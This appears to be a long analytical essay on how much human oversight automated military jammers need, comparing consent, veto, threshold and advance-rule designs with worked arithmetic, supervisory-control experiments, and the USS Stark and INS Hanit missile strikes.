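In the worked case the right side is about 0.56, so the officer has to refuse at least 44% of the wrong targets. If the delay lost none of the benefit and the check took no attention, the officer would only have to approve wrong targets less often than valid ones, so an officer who approves everything fails the test however short the delay is. If only 30% of the benefit remained after the delay, the officer would have to refuse about 73% of wrong targets. The officer therefore has to refuse the largest share of wrong targets when waiting loses the most benefit, which is often when there is the least time to check.

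A force can estimate a and r from exercises with planted false proposals. It should do this separately for each kind of request, because an officer with a good map may refuse nearly every target in the electricity company's yard and still miss most cases of mistaken identity elsewhere.

### Confidence thresholds that depend on harm

Commanders can use the same formula to set the confidence at which the machine should ask. With the careful officer and the other numbers unchanged, the thresholds are:

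| Harm of a mistake (H) | Do not jam | Ask | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Below 52% | 52% to 76% | Above 76% |
| 100 | Below 84% | 84% to 94% | Above 94% |
| 1,000 | Below 98.2% | 98.2% to 99.4% | Above 99.4% |

A fixed rule such as "ask below 90%" would therefore produce two kinds of error. At 80% confidence and H = 20, the machine would waste time asking a person when it should jam. At 95% confidence and H = 1,000, it would jam on its own when it should not jam at all.

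These thresholds are useful only if the confidence scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 targets with a score of 95% really are valid. If only 80 are valid and H is 100, the software would calculate an average gain of 4.5 from acting alone, but would actually lose an average of 12. Even asking the careful officer would lose 1.5, so the best choice would be not to jam. The error of 15 percentage points quadruples the expected harm, because 20 in 100 targets are wrong instead of 5.

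Poor calibration does the most damage when the score is too high, because the officer never receives a request. Confident mistakes like those with the bird photographs are a good reason to keep a separate trigger for unfamiliar signals.

The score also has to reflect how common hostile drones are in the area. Among the 1,000 drone links in the earlier example, a flagged drone had only about a 15% chance of being hostile. A classifier trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless drones could give a much higher figure.

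One precaution is to judge the training data before the mission. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* proposes a rating of data readiness from which commanders could quickly see how much risk they are accepting, and applies it to uncrewed aircraft that carry cognitive electronic warfare equipment. If the rating for a region were poor, a commander could raise the confidence the machine needs to act alone. The rating would not correct the machine's confidence scores, but it would at least keep a commander from assuming that a score of 95% is equally reliable in every region.

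### What silence means

Someone must decide in advance what the jammer will do if its request gets no answer. Under consent, it waits for approval. Under a time-limited veto, it announces what it intends to do and goes ahead when the countdown ends unless the officer refuses. These are neighbouring steps on the ten-step scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978, which Cummings and Mitchell reproduce in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*.

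Suppose the software proposes to jam a drone near the convoy and gives the officer 20 seconds to answer. If the officer checks the map and refuses in time, the jammer stays off whether the system requires consent or only allows a veto. The two arrangements differ when the officer is busy on the radio and misses the request. A jammer that needs consent stays off, so a hostile drone keeps filming the convoy, but the electricity company's drone is safe. If the officer only has a veto, the jammer turns on and stops the drone, whether it is hostile or the company's.

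The jammer also gets no reply if an opponent breaks the officer's data link. A jammer that needs the officer's consent then stays off, but one that can act unless vetoed may jam with nobody supervising it. Under a veto system, the jammer should therefore treat silence as permission only if the officer's screen has confirmed that the request arrived.

The formula also helps with the choice of default. Jamming late without an answer yields psB − (1 − p)H, which in the worked case is above zero only when H is below 114. Asking the careful officer is worthwhile only once H reaches about 120, so in that case the machine should treat silence as a no whenever a request is worth making.

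The result changes if less of the benefit is lost to the delay. With s = 0.9, asking is worthwhile once H is above about 42, and jamming late without an answer is better than not jamming until H reaches 171. Between those values, a veto is the better arrangement because a missed request does less damage under a veto. With the other numbers unchanged, this range exists only if at least 61% of the benefit survives the countdown.

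So a countdown suits a moderately harmful action that can wait. When almost no time remains, a countdown would use up most of the period in which jamming could help. It is then better for the machine to jam at once while the officer stands by to stop it, or for the commander to have ruled out jamming there beforehand.

### Experiments with consent and veto

The calculation assumes that an officer checks equally well under both arrangements, which may not be true. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated uncrewed aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Three people used each of four versions of the software. In the most automatic version, the aircraft armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed the action, with up to 30 seconds' notice. In the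 others, operators armed and fired the weapons themselves, with help that ranged from a text table to a timeline that recommended schedule changes. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13.

The veto group scored highest overall and kept its aircraft waiting least. But operators sometimes failed to stop an attack after a message cancelled the target. This happened eight times across the experiment, seven of them in the busier sessions, and the veto group made this error more often than two of the other groups. Cummings and Mitchell see this as a sign of automation bias and conclude that a veto may be unsuitable when a wrong action would have serious consequences. Their caution is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly, because the difference was not statistically significant and the group with the least help from the software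 also made more errors than the same two groups.

Operators correctly cancelled the arming or firing of a weapon in time on 13 occasions, but they used the veto button for only five of them. In the other cases, they commonly deleted the target from the aircraft's plan, although this took more steps. An officer supervising a jammer should also be able to delete a target, because refusing to jam the electricity company's drone does little good if the machine repeats the request ten seconds later.

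The group whose software recommended schedule changes did worst when busy. The display highlighted upcoming periods of heavy work, and operators tried to rearrange the whole mission while neglecting what was happening at the time. Cummings and Mitchell treat this version as the closest to consent, but it did not really test consent, because the machine never offered to fire and then waited for approval. Still, a display that warned the officer of ten possible jamming decisions in the next 15 minutes could distract them similarly.

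Other experiments don't settle whether requiring consent is better than allowing a veto. Cummings and Mitchell describe two by Ruff and colleagues, in which people supervised up to four simulated aircraft. Requiring consent worked better than manual control. In one experiment it also led to better performance and awareness than allowing a veto, but in the other there was no difference.

Consent can fail too, because people approve things they have not understood. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a conflict: either the instruction had incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure.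 They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

For this reason, a jamming request should describe the whole action, including its maximum area, band and duration, so that approval covers only what the officer has seen. Otherwise, an officer who approves "jam this drone link" may not realise that the machine will also widen the band if the drone changes frequency.

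### How many requests one officer can handle

A good threshold still fails if it produces more requests than the officer can answer. Suppose a quick check takes 15 seconds and six requests arrive every minute. The officer can answer at most four of the six, so over ten minutes 20 requests go unanswered. The machine leaves those 20 targets alone if it needs consent to jam, but jams them all without a human check if it only has to wait for a veto.

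An officer who takes requests in the order they arrive does even worse. After ten minutes, the next request in the queue is more than three minutes old, and its decision window has probably closed. The software therefore needs to remove expired requests and put the urgent and potentially harmful ones first.

Requests also tend to come in bunches. If three a minute arrive at random, the officer is busy for an average of only 45 seconds in each minute, but a request waits about 22 seconds on average before the officer looks at it. That wait reduces s for every request in the queue. The cost of attention, c, is higher in busy periods, when the time spent on one drone delays the decision about the next.

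Even this arithmetic assumes that the officer notices each request. In the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, aircraft waited mainly because operators had not noticed that the aircraft needed attention. This caused 63% of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones, while queues caused only 5% and 11%. Operators who lost track of their aircraft for longer also scored much lower, although this does not prove that one caused the other.

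*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* reached a similar conclusion by simulation. When its model included waiting times, the predicted number of aircraft one person could control fell by up to 67%, mostly because of lost awareness. Even with a highly automated veto system, it fell by 36%. If the same reductions applied to the officer's four requests a minute, which is only an assumption, the officer could handle about 1.3 to 2.6 a minute.

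Overloaded operators can recover by attending to fewer tasks. Cummings and Mitchell compare two operators in the busier sessions. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets, while the other tried to supervise all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six. An officer with too many requests to check should likewise be able to set some aside deliberately. The commander needs to decide beforehand how the machine handles those requests. It can reasonably act alone where a mistake would do little harm, but otherwise it should not jam until the officer is free to check.

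### Levels of delegation for pilots

A person can also agree with the machine before a mission which tasks need consent and what would change that. At a NATO symposium in 2002, Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, described a British system of this kind for fighter pilots. It has six levels:

| Level | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
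| Commanded | Nothing | Performs the task |
| At call | Gives advice on request | Asks for advice if necessary |
| Advisory | Offers advice | Accepts it or not |
| In support | Gives advice, and acts if authorised | Consents |
| Direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Can veto |
| Automatic | Acts | Monitors and can interrupt |

The pilot sets a normal level for each task before the flight, along with the events that may raise or lower it. Taylor and colleagues call these settings "contracts". During the flight, the pilot can inspect a change, ask why it happened and override it.

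They illustrate the system with an imaginary low-level mission. When the aircraft first detects the radar of a missile system, the computer proposes jamming and needs the pilot's consent. Sixteen seconds later a radar locks on to the aircraft, and jamming moves to the veto level. Stopping the jamming is automatic, which is sensible because stopping seldom needs permission, even when starting does. Chaff release starts at the automatic level but drops to the veto level when less than 30% remains, so that the pilot has a say in how to use the rest.

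Later in the mission, the computer infers from the pilot's gaze, physiological signals and lack of response that the pilot is under stress. It raises jamming from consent to veto for the rest of the flight, as the pilot had agreed beforehand. It also lowers the missile-avoidance manoeuvre from consent to advice, because the aircraft is short of fuel. A test pilot repeatedly and successfully flew much of the original scenario, which shows that a person can work with such a system, but not that pilots make fewer mistakes with it than with fixed levels.

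Raising the machine's autonomy when the person is overloaded makes sense for a lone aircraft under missile attack. An overloaded pilot answers later and probably catches fewer mistakes, which lowers the value of asking in the formula. The machine must then either jam without asking or not jam, depending on how much harm a mistake could do. It should usually jam over open country, but beside a hospital it should become more cautious when the person is overloaded, because that person can't be relied on to notice that it has chosen the wrong target. A contract for the convoy should therefore specify the place as well as the officer's workload.

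Forces can also adjust these levels between missions as they gain experience. At US Army Cyber Command, staff watch AI agents perform routine tasks, and a board then decides whether an agent may do a particular task unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). In October 2026 the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that all such work still had a human in the loop.

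A board for jammers could have analysts investigate a random sample of the cases in which the machine acted alone, including those with very high confidence scores, and use the errors they find to estimate p for the next mission. It could not rely on complaints, because the victims of jamming often don't know its cause.

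## What human oversight costs

Investigating a sample of a jammer's past decisions takes analysts' time but doesn't delay any jamming. Most other kinds of oversight also have drawbacks during the mission. It helps to consider each drawback separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The most obvious drawback of human oversight is losing an engagement to delay. Under the earlier assumptions, this happens only when the window is between 10 and 40 seconds.

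An approval that arrives too late to matter takes up the officer's attention and can also do harm. If an officer approves jamming a drone that has already filmed the convoy and left, the jamming may cut off the ambulances' radios for nothing. The software should therefore ignore any approval that arrives after the window for jamming has closed.

Trained staff are expensive too. Keeping one officer at a screen around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave, illness and training. Untrained reviewers would be cheaper but would catch fewer mistakes. According to the FCC, the US communications regulator, a July 2026 rule provides for training and certification for police and prison officers who want to disable drones.

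Oversight can also slow updates to the jammer's library. A specialist quoted by Breaking Defense said changes in opponents' tactics forced new versions every 24 hours. If a human review added 12 hours to each one, the library would be out of date for at least half of every day. Vedula and colleagues want updates within seconds or minutes. Dropping the review would not be enough to achieve that, because such updates also depend on new software, better hardware and equipment that can exchange data. Haigh told JED that permission to share data is harder to get than the technology to share it, and that the US has largely failed to adopt a NATO standard for sharing observations of the spectrum in real time. That delay comes from people who control data, most of whom never approve any jamming.

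### USS Stark, 1987

Two missile strikes on warships help show how much of a loss comes from waiting for a person. In May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The findings of fact in the Navy's investigation cover the attack almost minute by minute, though the opinions are blacked out in the released version (U.S. Navy, 2018).

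The crew never used a weapon or a countermeasure. The ship's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can shoot at missiles automatically, stayed on standby. The chaff launchers had to be armed by hand on deck, which took about 45 seconds, and a sailor did this only after the first missile was in the air. The technician who operated the gun had gone to the toilet. Nobody was operating the weapons control post, and the ship's second-in-command was sitting in its chair, waiting to discuss paperwork. At 21:03 a sailor asked to send the fighter a standard warning, and the officer in charge replied, "No, wait." Four minutes later the fighter launched its first missile, which hit the ship about two minutes after that.

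The captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. According to an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the operator of the electronic warfare console had also turned off the sound of its missile alarm, which he said went off too easily and distracted him from other signals.

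Historians disagree about whether an automatic gun would have saved the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute analysis suggests that the gun might have stopped both missiles if the crew had also turned the ship, because the missiles may have approached along the edge of the gun's blind zone. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical service, says in *No Higher Honor* that the ship's structure blocked the gun and that the gun was not ready, so the missing operator made little difference.

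Automatic jamming could not have saved the Stark, because the ship had no jammer. The electronic warfare equipment on this class of frigate could only detect signals, according to FAS's *AN/SLQ-32 Electronic Warfare (EW) system*, although a Pentagon source suggested otherwise in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. The Navy developed an add-on jammer for these frigates within six months of the attack. A version of the equipment for larger ships already had a quick-reaction mode, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1979) described as starting to jam a signal before fully analysing it. Its designers accepted a greater risk of jamming the wrong thing in return for speed.

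Automatic decoys are a more plausible remedy. Chaff spreads within seconds and, according to the U.S. Naval Institute analysis, could have worked even if launched very late. But the equipment would first have had to recognise the missile. Neither operator at the console saw a missile warning, and the ship's threat library may have been faulty or out of date. If so, an automatic launcher would not have fired.

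Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who investigated the attack on the Stark, concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed", the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports. The ship's skipper, Brindel, admitted failings by the watch but mainly blamed the radars and electronics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*.

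On either account, a 40-second check would have fitted into the missile's two-minute flight, but nobody had proposed a response to check. Three days earlier, when an Iraqi fighter came within 39 miles of the destroyer Coontz, the ship's crew radioed the pilot, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile and armed the chaff. That pilot never turned towards the ship, so its defences were not tested, but the crew had made these preparations in time.

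Making crews quicker to shoot is also dangerous. Fourteen months after the attack on the Stark, the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. In a letter endorsing the inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed the attack on the Stark among the events that formed the context for the shootdown.

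### INS Hanit, 2006

The Israeli warship Hanit is a better test of automatic jamming because it had a jammer. On 14 July 2006, Hezbollah fired a radar-guided C-802 missile at the ship as it patrolled about 16 kilometres off Beirut. The missile hit the stern and killed four sailors.

The navy first said it had left the ship's automatic interception system off because many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby (Greenberg, *Inquiry*). A later inquiry under Nir Maor, a reserve officer, found more serious failings. An officer had switched off the Barak anti-missile system an hour before the attack without telling the captain (The Jerusalem Post). That morning, senior officers had dismissed a warning about such missiles as imaginary. The crew had also not told the captain about a fault in a central radar (Greenberg, *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*).

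The jammer was probably not running either. According to a Defense News report that Herc the Merc (2007) copied to an internet forum in *Full details of the Hezbullah INS Hanit kill*, the electronic warfare equipment, decoys and Phalanx gun were in working order but on standby. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t Blame the Ship* quotes Defense News as blaming an electronic warfare officer for putting active defences on standby.

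Setting the ship's guns and missiles to automatic might not have helped much. In *Attack on INS Hanit*, the analyst Christopher Carlson (not the captain of the Sides) concluded from photographs of the damage that the missile came from directly astern. The ship's superstructure would have blocked the Phalanx gun even in automatic mode. The Barak missiles would have had a brief chance to intercept it, but only in automatic mode. Carlson does not assess jamming.

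The head of the navy, David Ben Bashat, argued that nothing could have prevented the hit, because two other ships had detected the missile and mistaken it for Israeli jets coming home. Their mistake is good evidence that people would have misread the radar picture, but weaker evidence that an automatic jammer would have failed. The jammer might have recognised the signal from the missile's own radar without anyone interpreting the picture.

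Globes (2006) reported that the operators had only 20 seconds to realise that they were under attack. The jammer needs 40 seconds with an officer's check and 10 without it, so it would probably have improved the ship's chances if it had been on and set to respond by itself. Nobody has published a test of that jammer against that missile, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

A second missile flew over the Hanit and sank a merchant ship tens of kilometres away. Jamming played no part in Carlson's explanation, which is that the missile descended too late to find the warship. But a missile deceived by a jammer can also fly on and hit another ship, which is one more reason for a captain to treat a shipping lane differently from the open sea.

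On both ships, the stated reason for keeping weapons out of automatic mode was the danger to friendly or harmless aircraft. That is a much weaker reason not to automate jammers and decoys, because their mistakes usually do less harm. A navy can reasonably let them respond to missiles automatically at sea while people keep control of the guns. Automating them has no benefit, however, if someone puts the equipment on standby without telling anyone.

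### A link that the opponent can jam

An officer supervising an uncrewed jammer usually needs a radio to communicate with it, whereas a captain can talk to the operator of the ship's jammer without one. The uncrewed jammer's request for approval therefore travels through the same spectrum that the two sides are fighting over, a problem peculiar to electronic warfare. According to Breaking Defense (2018), forces depend so heavily on sending and receiving signals that "everything can be detected, targeted, and disrupted".

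Suppose one message in ten fails in each direction. Of 100 requests, 90 would reach the officer, and the jammer would receive answers to 81. That average understates the risk, because failures would not be spread evenly. An opponent who wanted to use the human check against the convoy would jam the link just as the drones arrived, so the most important requests would all fail together.

Asking an officer for permission to jam can also give away positions. An aircraft that only listens is hard to find by radio, but an opponent may be able to locate it when it sends a request. This matters little if the officer approves, since the jamming will reveal the aircraft anyway, but if the officer refuses, the aircraft has exposed itself without jamming anything. The reply can reveal the officer's position too, and a command post may hold many people, whereas a drone carries none. JED mentions reports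 that Ukrainian forces have used Russian jamming signals to target command centres.

A narrow beam and short messages reduce the risk, but the officer also needs evidence, and a camera picture takes much longer to send than the words "hostile drone link, 85%". If a force leaves out the evidence to keep its messages short, the officer may go back to approving the machine's decisions without verifying them. One way to avoid this is to send the bulky evidence before the mission. If the officer already has the map and the flight list, the aircraft needs to transmit little more than a position.

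A jammer still depends on some communication links even when no officer checks its decisions. Breaking Defense points out that rapid library updates need high-capacity connections between front-line units and central hubs, which an opponent can attack with jammers, hacking or explosives. A jammer that learns on board depends less on these connections, though it still needs a way to receive an order to stop.

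### Delays in training and in operations

The documented delays in approving jamming occur in training. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Performing Electronic Attack in the United States and Canada* (2011) sets rules for tests, training and exercises. To jam in a nationally controlled frequency band, a unit must submit its request 60 days before it starts. In other bands, it normally needs only the agreement of local frequency managers.

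Exercises that jam satellite navigation or mobile phones are harder to arrange. Defense One (2025) reports that the United States has only two sites where they take place regularly, one in New Mexico and one in Nevada. Anywhere else, the FAA has to give permission and warn pilots, and it had issued only 10 advisories about GPS interruptions in 2025.

There is no comparable public figure for how long a commander takes to approve a unit's request to jam during operations. Project Spectrum Strike concerns permission to use frequencies, so its figures don't measure this. The 60-day rule isn't fair evidence that an officer is too slow to deal with a drone, because it gives other spectrum users time to object to an exercise, where no opponent requires a quick response.

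Officers who seldom practise with real jamming will probably be slower and less accurate when judging a request to jam in combat. More practice sites might therefore reduce delays and errors without removing any human checks.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also give a serious reason to wait for coordination. If exercises kept interfering with other users, the frequencies now available for jamming could face new restrictions.

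### What a force pays when it removes the check

Removing the officer saves time during the mission, but the force then has to rely mainly on testing for its confidence in the jammer. To be 95% confident that a jammer makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 10,000 decisions, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without one. At an assumed five minutes each, the trials take 2,500 hours, and the result applies only to conditions like those tested.

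The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues for fewer nominal human checks, but accepts that this evidence does not yet exist for most of the autonomous capabilities that forces are fielding or considering. It also mentions that reviewers' corrections can help train the software. Without them, engineers would need another way to find out which decisions were wrong.

Good test data can persuade a regulator to let a system operate. In April 2026 the FAA cleared the American military's anti-drone lasers for wider use near the Mexican border. DroneXL (2026) argues that the lasers had barely changed since the military shot down the Customs and Border Protection drone in February, and that new test data persuaded the FAA, including a test in which an automatic safety device kept the laser from firing as an airliner flew over. A jammer would need similar evidence. DroneXL adds that the agreement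 did not fix the poor coordination behind the February mistake, which destroyed a $30 million aircraft.

The officer also protects against rare, very large mistakes. Suppose that each unsupervised decision to jam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster as bad as 500 missed threats. A mission with 100 such decisions would have about a 1% chance of disaster, equivalent to an average loss of five missed threats per mission. An officer who could prevent half of these disasters would be worth keeping if the checks caused fewer than 2.5 missed threats per mission. Crews would still reasonably feel that the officer only slowed them down, because about 99 missions in 100 would pass without a disaster even if no one checked the decisions.

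Finally, a force can lose the permission of allies or the public to jam. Responsible Statecraft calls the New Mexico air ambulance accident the first known American civilian crash directly linked to military jamming tests, though the investigation is not over. It also cites FAA records of 233 GPS interference incidents in the south-western United States during 2017 and early 2018. People approved the New Mexico jamming, so a human decision doesn't guarantee public consent. But a government that could not name who decided to jam would probably find it harder to get permission again.

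### Four designs over 100 decisions

To compare these costs, suppose that a jammer's software proposes to jam 100 signals during one mission. Every number here is an assumption. Of the 100 signals, 75 are real threats and 25 are harmless. In each group, one in five leaves too little time for an officer's check.

The officer here is the careful one from the earlier calculation, who approves 95% of real threats and 30% of harmless targets. The officer spends 30 seconds on each request, including those that expire. Jamming works whenever it starts within the window.

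The commander has also written rules in advance. Their conditions hold for 65 of the signals, of which 60 are threats and five are harmless. The other 35 signals are doubtful, of which 15 are threats and 20 are harmless.

The four designs then work as follows:

- With approval of each action, the jammer transmits only if the officer agrees in time.
- With a veto, it transmits unless the officer refuses in time.
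- With advance rules, it jams the 65 signals that meet the conditions and leaves the rest alone.
- With thresholds, it jams the same 65 and asks about the doubtful 35, treating silence as a no.

| Design | Missed threats | Wrong targets | Officer's minutes | Total mistakes | Total mistakes with a careless officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 18 | 6 | 50 | 24 | 36 |
| Veto | 3 | 11 | 50 | 14 | 26 |
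| Advance rules | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Thresholds | 3.6 | 9.8 | 17.5 | 13.4 | 23 |

The fractions are averages over many such missions. When the officer must approve each action, 15 of the 18 missed threats are missed because there is no time to ask, and the other three because the officer wrongly refuses. When the officer has a veto instead, the jammer jams those 15 threats, but it also jams five harmless targets before the officer can object.

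With a careful officer, thresholds produce the fewest mistakes, slightly fewer than a veto, and take about a third of the officer's time. The advance rules need no attention during the mission, but somebody has to write them. If writing them takes two hours, they use more staff time than approving every action, unless they are used for at least three missions.

The ranking depends on how careful the officer is. The last column replaces the careful officer with one who approves 90% of harmless targets. Advance rules move from third to first because they don't depend on the officer. Thresholds fall to second, and approval of each action remains the worst. A force that has not tested its officers therefore can't know which design to choose.

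If the officer is careful and every window is long enough for a check, approval of each action moves from last place to joint first with the veto. Both result in 11.25 mistakes, compared with 11.75 for thresholds, but approval of each action still takes all 50 minutes.

Adding up mistakes also treats a missed threat and a wrong target as equally bad, which they would not be near a hospital. With the original assumptions, advance rules become the best of the four once a wrong target is about 2.4 times as bad as a missed threat. Once it is more than 12 times as bad, the commander would do better to leave the jammer off.

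If an opponent cut the link for the whole mission, the designs' results would differ much more. A jammer that needed approval would miss all 75 threats, while one that jammed unless a person objected would jam all 25 harmless targets. A jammer with thresholds would fall back on the advance rules, missing 15 threats and jamming five harmless targets, provided the commander had allowed it to continue without contact.

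### The missing measurements

The arithmetic is simple, but most of the numbers needed for it are not public. No one has published how often officers supervising jammers catch a wrong target or refuse a right one, or how often jammers misidentify signals in combat. There are also no published figures for how often, in practice, the time to decide is too short for a check, approval arrives too late, or an opponent cuts the link that carries it.

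An armed force could measure most of these costs itself by planting false proposals and keeping time-stamped records from jammers that show how long each request waited and whether the threat was still there when the answer came. Harm to people outside the force would be much harder to measure, because they may not know they were being jammed.
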